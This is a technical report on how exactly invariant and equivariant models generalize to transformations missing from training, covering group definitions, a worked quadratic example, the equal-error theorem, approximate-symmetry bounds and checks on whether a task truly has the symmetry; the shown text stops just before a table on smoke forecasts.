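# How exactly invariant models generalize to transformations absent from training, and what breaks the guarantee

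## What exact invariance is and how it differs from learning with less data

An invariant model is a machine-learning model whose output does not change when its input undergoes a chosen kind of transformation, such as a rotation, a shift or a reordering. For example, a classifier for tissue slides should return the same diagnosis whichever way the technician orients the slide. Developers can train the model on many rotated slides until it mostly ignores orientation, or they can write its formula so that a slide and its rotated copy give the same result whatever the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Such a formula gives *exact* invariance, meaning that the equality holds, up to rounding, for every input and every weight setting, even before training. Invariance that holds only with a visible error is *approximate*.

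Exact invariance matters most for transformations absent from the training data. If the right answers do not depend on a transformation, an exactly invariant model provably makes the same error on a transformed input as on the original, even if no training example was transformed that way. Symmetric models also often need fewer training examples. These two advantages are easy to confuse, but a model can have either without the other.

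### Groups, orbits and the two equations

A *group* is a set of transformations in which combining any two, or undoing any one, gives a transformation that is also in the set. For example, the turns of a square by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. A 90° turn followed by a 180° turn is a 270° turn, and a further 90° turn brings the square back to where it started. The turns by 0° and 90° alone do not form a group, because two 90° turns make a 180° turn, which is missing from the set. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) uses this example to present the formal definition, which also requires a transformation that does nothing and associativity, meaning that three transformations applied in a fixed order give the same result however they are bracketed.

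A group *acts* on inputs when each transformation g turns an input x into another input, written gx, and applying h and then g is the same as applying the combined transformation gh. The *orbit* of x is the set of inputs that the group can turn x into. The orbit of a picture of the Mona Lisa under quarter-turns contains four pictures.

A model f is *invariant* if f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group and every input x. It is *equivariant* if f(gx) = g f(x), so that transforming the input transforms the output in a known way. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) gives two examples from chemistry. Rotating a molecule does not change its ionization energy, so a model of that energy should be invariant. The molecule's magnetic moment is a vector that rotates with it, so a model of the moment should be equivariant.

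Three groups come up again and again:

- **Reordering a set.** Take the list (2, 3, 7), where the order carries no meaning. Its orbit has six orderings, and a list of ten different numbers has 3,628,800. The sum is invariant. Subtracting the mean from each entry is equivariant: (2, 3, 7) becomes (−2, −1, 3), and the reordered list (7, 2, 3) becomes (3, −2, −1).
- **Shifting an image.** A model that reports whether a photograph contains a dog should be invariant to shifts. A model that draws the dog's outline should be equivariant, because the outline ought to move by as many pixels as the dog does. A real photograph loses a strip at one edge when it shifts, and nobody can undo that loss, so shifts form a true group only on an endless canvas or on one that wraps round.
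- **Rotating a point cloud.** A point cloud is a list of positions in space, such as the atoms of a molecule. A rotation multiplies every position by the same matrix. Distances between points stay the same, so any function of the distances is invariant, while the center of the cloud is equivariant. This orbit is infinite, and no data set can contain all of it.

The groups can also be combined. *A Complete Guide to Spherical Equivariant Graph Transformers* (2025) lists reordering, shifting and rotation together as the symmetries that a network for three-dimensional structures should respect.

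### Why training data do not settle what happens elsewhere

*Distribution shift* occurs when the inputs a model receives in use differ in kind from those in its training set. Transformations often cause it. In *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, Mouli and Ribeiro (2021) point out that people who assemble image collections look for variety where it affects the label. Orientation usually does not affect the label, so nearly all the pictures are upright, and the collection lacks the rotated images that a tilted camera later produces.

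Training searches for weights that give a small error on the training examples. If two weight settings give the same outputs on those examples, the data give no basis for choosing between them, however much their outputs differ on other inputs. In Mouli and Ribeiro's example, the training set contains infinitely many copies of the sequence (A, B), all labeled C, and no copy of (B, A), so the probability of C given (B, A) is undefined. They argue that a bigger model does not help, because the gap comes from assuming that data alone determine the answer, not from limited capacity.

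An ordinary neural network still returns a number for such inputs, and its construction largely determines which number. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted small networks to the curve x² on inputs between −3 and 3. The curve fitted by a ReLU network is made of straight pieces, and the last piece continues beyond the data, roughly along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 that line gives 27, while the true value is 36. A network with GELU units, a smoother kind common in language models, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error inside the interval about eightfold, because the extra points showed where the joints between the pieces belong, but they did not constrain the curve outside the interval. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that a two-layer ReLU network soon becomes a straight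 line along any direction away from the origin, whatever the target does.

Invariance changes which inputs count as outside the training data. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) reports small networks whose predictions agree on the inputs covered by training but differ between them. It notes that a translation-invariant model is an exception, behaving predictably on shifted inputs even where there were no training data, because it treats a shifted copy of a training image as the same image.

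### Two benefits, each possible without the other

*Sample efficiency* means reaching a given accuracy with fewer training examples when the test data resemble the training data. *Robustness to unseen transformations* means behaving correctly on inputs transformed in ways that are absent from the training set. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) lists the two as separate advantages of a symmetric architecture.

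The theory of sample efficiency assumes that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache and Trivedi, 2023) defines generalization error as the gap between the error on a training sample and the expected error on the distribution that produced the sample. Building in a symmetry narrows that gap because a model without it must use examples to learn what to ignore. An invariant model treats a whole orbit as one example, so a group with n members might be expected to reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about n. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2023) proves that in kernel regression, a classical method that predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs, invariance to a finite group in effect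 multiplies the number of samples by the group's size.

Whether neural networks save as much data is less certain. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) varied the group size in a synthetic task and estimated how the saving grows with it. Theory predicts an exponent of 1. Adly estimated 1.28, but the more cautious of two uncertainty ranges ran from −0.63 to 1.72, which includes the possibility of no saving.

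On photographs, built-in symmetry can greatly reduce the training data needed, but its benefit can disappear as the data set grows. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built quarter-turn symmetry into ConvNeXt, a standard image network, and trained the symmetric and original versions from scratch on nine data sets. The symmetric version was 10.26 percentage points more accurate on average. This advantage shrank by 9.72 points for every tenfold increase in training images, a trend that reaches zero near 267,000 images. After pretraining on the large ImageNet collection, the symmetric version was 2.84 points less accurate than the original.

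The classifier with that 10.26-point gain is not rotation-invariant. Its inner layers are equivariant, but its last layer gives each of the four orientations its own weights, so rotating a photograph can change the predicted class. A variant with an invariant last stage gained only 5.29 points on ordinary test pictures.

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, found the opposite combination. The task was to predict how a three-dimensional point cloud moves in one step, and all the training clouds had orientations within a 90° range about one axis. Wang tested an equivariant network and a larger ordinary network on new clouds within that range and on the same new clouds after random rotations. In the table, an error of 1 is what a model would get by predicting no change.

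| Training examples | Equivariant network, any rotation | Ordinary network, rotations within the training range | Ordinary network, random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.939 | 0.900 | 2.03 |
| 64 | 0.677 | 0.565 | 2.07 |
| 128 | 0.647 | 0.327 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 0.433 | 0.217 | 3.15 |

Within the training range, the ordinary network has lower error than the equivariant network at every training-set size, so symmetry saved no data there. Under random rotations, the ordinary network's error never falls below 1.66, while the equivariant network's error is the same whatever the rotation. The equivariant network's error is mediocre, and symmetry did not lower it. Part of the ordinary network's failure came from limiting training to 600 updates. When Wang trained it for longer as the data grew, its error on random rotations fell to about 0.6 at 2,048 examples, still 2.4 times that of the equivariant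 network. With more examples from the training range, the error rose again, reaching 0.96 at 8,192.

### A worked example: one axis of data

A model with three weights is enough to see both benefits. Let the true rule be y = x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the origin, and let every training point lie on the x₁ axis: (1, 0), (2, 0) and (−3, 0), with the values 1, 4 and 9. The ordinary model is

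a·x₁² + b·x₂² + c·x₁x₂.

At a training point (t, 0), the model predicts a·t². The total squared error is the sum of (a·t² − t²)² over the training points, which equals (a − 1)² times the sum of the t⁴ and is zero when a = 1. The error does not depend on b or c, so when a = 1, the weights b = −5 and c = 40 fit the data as perfectly as b = 1 and c = 0.

The trained values of b and c depend on the training method. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Here b and c have no effect, so they keep their starting values. If those are random, the prediction at (0, 2) is four times a random number. A method that picks the smallest weights that fit the data sets both to zero and leaves the model x₁², which predicts 0 at (0, 2) when the correct value is 4. On the circle of radius 2, this model's error at angle θ from the axis is 4 sin²θ, which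 is 0 at 0°, 2 at 45° and 4 at 90°. Adding a million more points on the axis would not help, because it would increase only the sum of the t⁴ and the formula still would not contain b or c.

The rotation-invariant model is w·(x₁² + x₂²). Training on the single point (1, 0), with value 1, gives w = 1, and the model is then right everywhere. The point (0, 2) is a quarter-turn away from (2, 0), so the model must return the same value, 4, for both.

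One can also start from the ordinary model and require it to be invariant. A quarter-turn sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁), which changes the formula to b·x₁² + a·x₂² − c·x₁x₂. For this to equal the original at every point, b must equal a and c must be zero, and no amount of data on the axis could establish either condition.

If the training points are spread out, the ordinary model can recover all three weights from (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and it is then correct everywhere too. The invariant model needs only one point instead of three, so it is more sample-efficient. But if all the training points lie on the axis, the ordinary model can't recover all three weights from any number of them, so the difference between the models is no longer one of sample efficiency.

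Rotation doesn't change a point's distance from the origin, so rotation invariance doesn't determine how predictions should vary with that distance. Suppose the true rule were (x₁² + x₂²)² and all the training points lay at distance 1 from the origin. The invariant model would again learn w = 1. It would be correct in every direction at distance 1, but at distance 2 it would predict 4 when the true value is 16. More generally, Rocha and colleagues say that built-in symmetry is exact along the directions in which the group moves an input, and that in all other directions the model extrapolates as an ordinary network does.

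### The equation in a running system

The guarantee holds in practice only if f(gx) = f(x) for the whole chain from sensor to output. Sampling can break this equality. A quarter-turn moves each pixel of a square image exactly onto a grid position, which is why Hölzl and colleagues chose the group of quarter-turns. A 30° turn moves most pixels between grid positions, so software has to fill the grid with averages of nearby pixels.

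Preprocessing can do more damage. Suppose a routine step in the example above divides x₁ by 3 and leaves x₂ alone. The invariant model still fits every point on the axis, now with w = 9, but at (0, 2) it predicts 36.

Floating-point arithmetic adds its own errors, which are usually tiny. In Wang's experiments, the two sides of the equivariance equation differed by about 10⁻¹⁶ in a shallow double-precision network and by roughly 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ in deeper single-precision ones. Larger gaps also occur in networks designed to be equivariant. In *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization*, Wang, Walters and Yu (2020) claim equivariance only "up to discretization error" for their fluid-flow networks. They measured a mismatch of zero when they added a constant velocity to the whole flow, but 1,190 for rotations, compared with 5,895 for an ordinary network.

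## What the guarantee says, why it holds and what it leaves out

An equivariant model makes the same error on a transformed input as on the original, provided that the correct answer transforms in the same way and the *loss*, which measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer, does not depend on the transformation. The guarantee does not limit the size of that error.

### The theorem and its proof

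Write x for an input, y for its correct answer, f for the model and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss. For every transformation g in the group, the theorem assumes that:

- the model is equivariant, so f(gx) = g f(x);
- the task has the same symmetry, so the correct answer for gx is gy;
- transforming the prediction and the answer together leaves the loss unchanged, so ℓ(ga, gb) = ℓ(a, b).

The loss on the transformed example is then

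ℓ(f(gx), gy) = ℓ(g f(x), gy) = ℓ(f(x), y).

The first equality holds because the model is equivariant, and the second because of the assumption about the loss. The correct answer for gx is gy because the task is symmetric. For an invariant model, the transformation doesn't change outputs, so the prediction and the correct answer are the same for gx as for x, and the result holds for any loss.

The theorem fails for some common losses when the output is a vector. Suppose a model's prediction of a molecule's magnetic moment is off by the vector (1, 0), and the molecule turns by 45°. The error vector turns with it and becomes (0.71, 0.71). Its length is still 1, so a loss based on length stays the same. But the sum of the absolute errors in the two components rises from 1 to 1.41, although the prediction is no worse. Other transformations change the loss by a known factor. Wang and colleagues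 treat rescaled fluid flows this way. If every velocity doubles, the typical error of an equivariant forecast also doubles.

The *risk* of a model is its average loss over the input distribution. Since the loss at gx equals the loss at x for each input, the risk on transformed data equals the risk on the original data. *LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025), which presents a method for learning symmetries from data, proves this equality as the exact case of a more general bound.

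The equality also holds when a model runs repeatedly on its own output, as in a multi-step forecast. If one step is equivariant, then f(f(gx)) = f(g f(x)) = g f(f(x)), and so on for any number of steps. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) proves this for world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions. If the equality holds for g and for h at every input, it also holds for g after h, so a developer only has to verify it for a few transformations that generate the rest. For example, six independent on-off symmetries generate 64 combinations, and six checks cover them all.

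### An adversary gains nothing by choosing the transformation

The theorem applies to each input separately, which makes it stronger than a statement about average accuracy. Suppose an ordinary classifier is 95% accurate at each of 20 orientations. If no image is misclassified at more than one orientation, then every image is misclassified at exactly one, and someone who chooses the orientation separately for each image can make the classifier wrong on all of them. An exactly invariant classifier with 95% accuracy classifies the same 95% of images correctly at every orientation, so its worst-case accuracy is also 95%.

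*Training or Architecture?* (2021) measures accuracy by the worst result over all rotations of each image. It argues that training on rotated copies can never prove invariance, even if the training searches for the rotations the network handles worst.

Exact equivariance also helps with statistical guarantees. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) estimates how many steps ahead a forecast remains reliable, with a chosen probability of being wrong. Covering many orientations at once normally means adding up their probabilities of failure, so 20 orientations at 5% each would give a useless upper bound of 100%. With exact equivariance, a forecast that fails at one orientation fails at all of them, so the probability of any failure stays at 5%.

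The proof also does not depend on training. A network with random weights has the same error at every orientation, and the network remains equivariant after each training step. Wang therefore treats a measured ratio of 1.00 between the errors on unseen and seen orientations as a check that the code is correct. Because the theorem guarantees that ratio, repeating the measurement on more data sets adds no independent evidence.

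*Certified World Models* proves that only an equivariant model has equal errors on *every* task with the symmetry, when error is measured as a distance that the transformations preserve. A model that isn't invariant can still have equal errors in a single test. Suppose the correct answer is 4 for both an input and its rotated copy, and the model predicts 5 for the input and 3 for the copy. Both errors are 1. If the correct answer had been 5 for both, the same predictions would have had errors of 0 and 2.

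In the proof, the task depends on the model. If only the trivial transformation leaves x in place, then for any value c there is a symmetric task whose correct answer is c at x and therefore gc at gx. Equal errors on this task mean that f(x) is as far from c as f(gx) is from gc. Setting c = f(x) makes the error at x zero, so the error at gx must also be zero, which gives f(gx) = g f(x).

### Why augmentation over the same group adds nothing

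Data augmentation trains a model on transformed copies of the data so that it learns the symmetry. An exactly equivariant model learns nothing new from these copies. The theorem holds at every weight setting, so the loss on (gx, gy) and the loss on (x, y) are the same function of the weights. They therefore have the same gradient, the list of slopes that training uses to adjust each weight.

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, follow this through a whole training run. If two copies of an equivariant network start from the same weights, and one trains on the original examples while the other trains on transformed versions, their first updates are identical. They therefore still have the same weights, so all later updates are identical too. This holds even if each example is transformed differently, so a data set in which every object faces north trains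 the network exactly as the same objects turned randomly would. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) finds the same agreement for an idealized form of training in which the weights change continuously.

The quadratic example from the previous section shows how an invariant model differs from an ordinary one. For the invariant model w·(x₁² + x₂²), the point (1, 0) with value 1 and its quarter-turned copy (0, 1) both give the squared error (w − 1)². For the ordinary model a·x₁² + b·x₂² + c·x₁x₂, the original gives (a − 1)² and the copy gives (b − 1)², so only the copy gives information about b. A further copy at 45° determines c.

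If you add nine rotated copies of every example to a rotation-invariant network's training set, each pass through the data takes ten times as long, but the average gradient stays the same. If only some examples get copies, those examples count for more. Where a transformation rescales the loss, as in the fluid flows of Wang and colleagues, a copy has the same effect as the original with a different weight. The network may well still learn something from transformations outside the group, such as recoloring or cropping.

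A model that learns the same thing from every orientation cannot use orientation as a clue. Lawrence and colleagues proved the result to show that an equivariant model loses useful information when the way objects face in a data set helps to predict their labels.

### How far an approximate symmetry carries

Many networks satisfy the equivariance equation only approximately. Suppose that f(gx) never differs from g f(x) by more than ε, and that the loss is *L-Lipschitz*, meaning that moving a prediction by a distance d changes the loss by at most L·d. Then

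ℓ(f(gx), gy) ≤ ℓ(g f(x), gy) + Lε = ℓ(f(x), y) + Lε.

The loss also cannot fall by more than Lε, by the same argument in the other direction, and averaging gives the same limits for the risk. Absolute error has L = 1, so a model with a mean absolute error of 0.30 and a mismatch of at most 0.02 has a mean absolute error between 0.28 and 0.32 on transformed data. Squared error has no single L because it becomes steeper as the error grows, but L = 2B works if errors never exceed B.

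The bound in the LieAugmenter paper uses the average mismatch instead of the largest. For a given transformation, the risk on transformed data is at most the original risk plus L times the mean mismatch. The mean is much easier to estimate than a maximum over all possible inputs, but the resulting bound limits only the average loss. It does not hold against someone who picks a different transformation for each input.

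Santos-Escriche and colleagues also bound the mismatch in terms of their training loss, which penalizes the distance between the prediction for a transformed input and the transformed label. The average mismatch over the sampled transformations is at most this penalty plus a multiple of the ordinary prediction error. A small training loss on a finite sample does not by itself establish that the average penalty or the average prediction error is small on new data.

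Their experiments show that we can learn little about accuracy from the bound when the mismatch is large. They trained networks on handwritten digits at angles from −90° to 90° and tested them on the other half of the circle. A network trained with rotations through the full circle had an equivariance error of 3.87 and an accuracy of 99.09%. Augerino+, a method that tries to learn the right rotations, had nearly the same equivariance error, 3.97, but an accuracy of only 57.68%.

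One result in that experiment, from a network designed to be invariant to quarter-turns, is hard to reconcile with the exact theorem. Two quarter-turns carry every test angle into the training range, so the network should have been equally accurate on the training and test angles. But its test accuracy was 55.60%, almost the same as the 55.24% of an ordinary network without augmentation. It reached 96.78% when the training and test sets both included all angles. Unless it also did badly on the training angles, which seems unlikely, some part of the network or the image processing must have broken the symmetry.

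For regression, Wang and colleagues use the triangle inequality to prove a similar bound. The error after a rotation is at most the original error plus the mismatch. The actual increase can be much smaller than the mismatch. The forecast error of their rotation-equivariant network rose only from about 650 to 760 on rotated flows, despite the mismatch of 1,190 mentioned earlier.

Small mismatches can grow when a model runs on its own output. Wang shows that the growth depends on whether the predicted system amplifies or shrinks small differences. If it doubles them at every step, a mismatch of one millionth reaches about 1 after 20 steps. If it shrinks them, the accumulated mismatch levels off. A mismatch of exactly zero stays at zero in both cases.

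### When the predicted class can change

Accuracy needs a separate bound because a tiny change in scores can make a correct prediction wrong. A classifier predicts the class with the highest score, and its *margin* is the gap between that score and the second highest. If every score changes by at most ε, the highest score falls by at most ε and any other score rises by at most ε, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2ε. The predicted class can therefore change only if the margin is 2ε or less.

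For example, suppose the two highest scores are 5.0 and 4.7, a margin of 0.3. If each score can change by at most 0.1, the worst case is 4.9 against 4.8, and the prediction stays the same. If each can change by 0.2, the first could fall to 4.8 and the second rise to 4.9, which would change the prediction.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a slightly sharper version, in which the prediction can change only if the margin is no larger than the winner's change plus the largest change among the other classes. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) shows that accuracy can change by at most the share of inputs whose margin is 2ε or less. If 40 of 10,000 test images have margins that small, a transformation can raise or lower accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

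A small margin makes a label change possible but not certain. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) studies text classifiers whose probabilities vary slightly with the other texts in the same batch. In all 375 observed label changes, the margin was at most twice the movement, but only 56.5% of the cases that met this condition changed label.

The largest possible movement of the scores is often unknown, so Kalita and Singh estimate a threshold for the margin from sample images, which need no labels. They apply a fixed set of small changes to each image, such as slight rotation and blur, and use the movement of the scores to calculate how large a margin would rule out a change of class. With 99 images and a 5% limit on failures, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these margins. A new image receives a certificate if its margin is above the threshold. The chance that an image receives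 a certificate and then changes class is at most 5%, provided that the new image comes from the same source as the sample.

This limit held in all 84 runs, but it is weaker than the exact theorem. It covers only the changes used to set the threshold, it permits some failures, and the threshold may be too low if the images in use differ from the sample.

### Equal error can still be large

In this report, *flat error* means error that is the same size for every transformation in the group, whether that size is large or small. Suppose training stops at w = 0.9 in the quadratic example, where the correct weight is 1. On the circle of radius 2, the model predicts 3.6 at every angle, while the correct value is 4, so the error is 0.4 everywhere. With w = −7, the model predicts −28 and the error is 32 at every angle. A model that always returns zero is also perfectly invariant, and its error on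 this circle is 4 at every angle.

Wang points out that having the same error across transformations extends a model's existing accuracy to transformed inputs but doesn't improve it. In the point-cloud experiment, the equivariant network's error was the same at every rotation, as the theorem guarantees, but it was mediocre. A claim about robustness therefore needs to include both the ratio between the errors on transformed and original inputs and the error itself.

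Lawrence and colleagues classified shapes from ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional models of everyday objects, most of which face a standard way. The equivariant classifier was the least accurate of three on objects in their usual position.

| Model | Accuracy on aligned shapes | Accuracy on randomly rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 78.14% | 16.91% |
| Ordinary network trained with rotations | 61.97% | 62.39% |
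| Equivariant network | 60.06% | The same, by the theorem |

The ordinary network is the best choice by a wide margin if every object will arrive in its standard position, but it is almost useless if objects may arrive at any angle. Training it with rotations lowered its score on aligned shapes to about 62%, so most of its advantage appears to come from relying on orientation.

An invariant model still has to learn from a finite sample. If the only training point in the quadratic example is (1, 0), and a faulty instrument records its value as 0.9, then training gives w = 0.9. The symmetry spreads that error to every angle, just as it would spread a correct value.

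For linear regression, Lawrence and colleagues calculate how the error depends on the amount of data. Let d be the number of weights in the ordinary model, d₀ the number that remain free once the model has to be invariant, n the number of training examples and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels. With normally distributed inputs and n larger than d + 1, the expected squared error, apart from the noise itself, is

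σ²d / (n − d − 1) for the ordinary model, and σ²d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1) for the invariant one.

When d = 20, d₀ = 5 and σ² = 1, the non-invariant model has an error of 2.22 with 30 examples and 0.072 with 300. The invariant model has lower errors of 0.21 and 0.017, but it also needs data to reduce its error.

### Inputs that the guarantee does not reach

The theorem guarantees equal outputs only for inputs in the same orbit. Suppose a rotation-invariant classifier is trained on a hundred chairs and then given a new design. It will give the new chair the same label at every angle, but that label may be wrong, because no rotation turns a training chair into the new one. Recognizing new designs depends on ordinary generalization, for which the variety of the training chairs matters.

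The guarantee also covers only transformations in the group. Invariance to quarter-turns does not imply invariance to a 30° turn. Wang notes that when the objects in a scene interact, rotating the whole scene is still a symmetry but rotating one object is not. A model has to learn from data how new arrangements of the objects behave.

Some transformations outside the group closely resemble those inside it. *Cyclic* shifts, which wrap round the edges of an image, form a group, but the shifts that a moving camera produces do not. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that methods designed for cyclic shifts fail on these realistic shifts, even when they are tiny.

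Invariance can even make a model more sensitive to other changes. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) analyzes two gray images, one with a white dot and one with a black dot in the same place. Gray is 0, white is 1 and black is −1. An ordinary linear classifier can ignore every pixel except the dot, and an attacker then has to change that pixel by 1 to reach the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier that is invariant to cyclic shifts must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the total brightness. In a 28 by 28 image, an attacker can then reach the boundary by changing each of the 784 pixels by 1/784. The length of that change (the square root of the sum of squares) is 1/28, compared with 1 for the ordinary classifier.

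Singla and colleagues also found that, on real data sets, shift-invariant networks were less robust to such attacks. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only adversaries who choose a shift and change the pixels in no other way.

Equivariance can extend protection against small pixel changes, but that protection has to come from another source. Suppose a separate analysis proves that an invariant classifier f gives the same prediction for x and x + δ, for any change δ up to a certain size. Since f(g(x + δ)) = f(x + δ) for every transformation g in the group, the prediction also stays the same when the change is followed by g. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) uses this property to apply existing robustness proofs to graphs, point clouds and molecules, without a separate proof for each reordered or rotated copy.

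## Checking that the task and the recorded data have the symmetry

The guarantee assumes that if y is the correct answer for an input x, then the transformed answer gy is correct for the transformed input gx. Whether this holds depends on the task, not the architecture. The guarantee also assumes that the transformation maps one recorded input to another. This fails for a photograph of a mug when the mug is rotated to show its far side, because no operation on the pixels can recover the side that faced away from the camera. A developer can check both assumptions before building the model.

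### Does the right answer follow the transformation?

Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, compare the symmetry of a model with the inputs that can occur in its task. They distinguish three cases:

- The symmetry is *correct* if every transformed input can also occur, and its right answer is the one that the symmetry requires.
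- It is *incorrect* if some transformed input can occur but has a different right answer.
- It is *extrinsic* if the transformed inputs cannot occur, so the task gives them no right answer.

Rotating handwritten digits by 180 degrees gives an example of each. An 8 is still an 8, a 6 becomes a 9, and a 4 becomes a shape that nobody writes.

A claim about unseen transformations depends on the inputs the model will receive in use. If all the training photographs are upright, every rotation looks extrinsic, so the developer needs a reason from outside the training data to believe that a rotated photograph keeps its label. For example, the developer may know that pathologists read a slide the same way at any angle.

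### The least error an invariant classifier can make

An invariant classifier gives every input in an orbit the same label. If the orbit contains inputs with different right labels, the classifier does best by choosing the most probable one, and it is wrong on the rest. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) turns this into a lower bound. For a finite group it is

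error ≥ sum over all orbits of (probability of the orbit − probability of its most common label).

Suppose each of the ten digits makes up 10% of the images, and a half turn changes every 6 into an equally probable 9. The orbits that contain a 6 and a 9 then have a total probability of 20%. A classifier that is invariant to half turns must give both images in an orbit the same label, so it gets at least half of that 20% wrong and cannot exceed 90% accuracy, whatever its size or training. If 6s made up 12% of the images and 9s 8%, the best such classifier would label them all 6, with an error of 8%. Real handwriting lowers the bound on the error a little, because many people write a 9 with a straight tail and few people write a 6 that looks like that 9 upside down.

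Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, avoided the problem by leaving the 9s out of their tests on rotated digits, so their accuracies apply to a task with only nine digit classes. Pictures can be ambiguous in the same way. The benchmark in *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) includes images whose interpretation changes when they are rotated by 180 degrees.

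Some tasks require equivariance rather than invariance. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether AI models can tell if a photograph has been rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. Each photograph appears at all four angles, with a different correct answer each time, so an invariant model, which gives the same answer at every angle, would score exactly 25%. Rotating the photograph by another 90° adds 90° to the correct answer. An equivariant model's answer would change in the same way, so the model would be right about a photograph at all four angles or wrong at all four. It would still have to learn which way up a photograph should be.

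Wang, Park and colleagues tested their own version of the bound with pairs of images of three colored ducks. The second image showed the ducks turned by a multiple of 45°, and the network had to predict the angle. They then reversed the sign of the answer whenever the yellow duck stood to the left of the orange one. Turning both images together changes which duck is on the left, so half of each orbit had the answer θ and half had −θ. These answers are the same for 0° and 180°, which make up a quarter of the pairs. An invariant network can therefore be right on at most all of that quarter and half of the other pairs, which gives 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%. The trained invariant network's accuracy matched this limit, and an ordinary network did better.

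An extrinsic symmetry adds nothing to this error bound, and it can help. In six other versions of the duck task, including one with a tilted camera, rotating an image produced one that could not occur in the task. The equivariant network still beat the ordinary one in all six, especially with little training data.

Invariance to a transformation that never occurs in the data can also reduce accuracy. *A General Theory* describes a linear classifier for four points in space that must be invariant to flipping the sign of the third coordinate. The flipped points never occur, but the classifier must still give that coordinate a weight of zero, so it can't use any information the coordinate contains. For two of the 16 ways to assign two labels to the four points, this classifier gets at most three points right. For example, if the points form a square when the third coordinate is removed, no straight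 line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other.

### Gravity, upright pictures and external fields

Many tasks fail the first check because the inputs leave out a direction that affects the answer, such as the direction of gravity. Suppose a rotation-equivariant model has to predict where a ball will be after one second, given only its position and velocity. If the ball starts at rest at the origin, both inputs are zero vectors, which rotations leave unchanged. The prediction must also stay the same under every rotation, so it must be the zero vector. Whatever its weights, the model therefore predicts that the ball will stay at the origin, although a real ball falls 4.9 meters.

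Adding the gravity vector as an input that rotates with the others fixes this. The ball's position after time t is x + vt + ½at², where x and v are its starting position and velocity, and a is the acceleration due to gravity. Rotating x, v and a together rotates the result, so an equivariant model can learn the formula.

Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023) explain the remedy in *Towards fully covariant machine learning* by distinguishing a change of coordinates from a physical rotation. Rotating the coordinate axes changes the components of every vector, including gravity, but cannot affect what happens. Rotating the apparatus leaves gravity pointing down, so it is a symmetry only when the rotation is about the vertical axis.

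A model that takes gravity as an input is equivariant to all rotations, but in a laboratory where gravity always points the same way, the guarantee applies only between arrangements that differ by a rotation about the vertical. The other rotations matter when gravity's direction varies in the data, as it does when a tilted phone records motion along its own axes.

The same remedy works for other directions:

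- **External fields.** In an electric field, a molecule's energy includes the term −pE cos θ, where p is the strength of its dipole, E is the strength of the field and θ is the angle between them. Turning the molecule alone changes the energy, but turning the molecule and the field together does not.
- **Digits.** Makers of billiard balls print a line under the 6 and the 9. The line turns with the digit, so a 6 that is upside down has its line on top and no longer matches a 9.
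- **Upright photographs.** A camera's tilt sensor can supply the upward direction. A model that is invariant to rotating the picture and this direction together can still use the fact that chairs usually stand on their legs.

It may be unclear which direction is missing from the model's inputs. Villar and colleagues trained an equivariant model to predict the motion of a double pendulum with springs, and had it learn an unknown vector along with its weights. The learned vector ended up within 0.00016 radians (about 0.01°) of the line of gravity, and the model was almost as accurate as one that received the true vector. They also suggest repeating a physical experiment with the object in different orientations. If a protein folds differently when rotated, at least one more vector affects the result, and the model needs it as an input.

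### When the symmetry is only nearly right

Some systems are only approximately symmetric. For example, heat spreads almost equally in all directions through a metal plate of slightly uneven thickness. Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*, prove that a strictly equivariant model must make errors on such a system.

Let y(x) be the true answer for x, and suppose that y(gx) and g y(x) are a distance ε apart. The model's prediction for gx is f(gx) = g f(x), so its error at gx is the distance from g f(x) to y(gx). If g preserves distances, as rotations do, the model's error at x equals the distance from g f(x) to g y(x). By the triangle inequality, the two errors add up to at least ε, so at least one of them is ε/2 or more.

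Wang, Walters and Yu therefore built *relaxed* networks. A standard rotation-equivariant filter is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, with one set of weights for the whole filter. In a relaxed filter, the weights can vary across the filter. They start out equal and training penalizes differences between them, so the network departs from the symmetry only where this improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

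The networks were tested on simulated smoke and on NASA measurements of turbulent jets. In the smoke simulations, the source positions and the direction of the buoyant force had quarter-turn symmetry, but the strength of the force varied with position. The table gives the root-mean-square error of 20-step forecasts.

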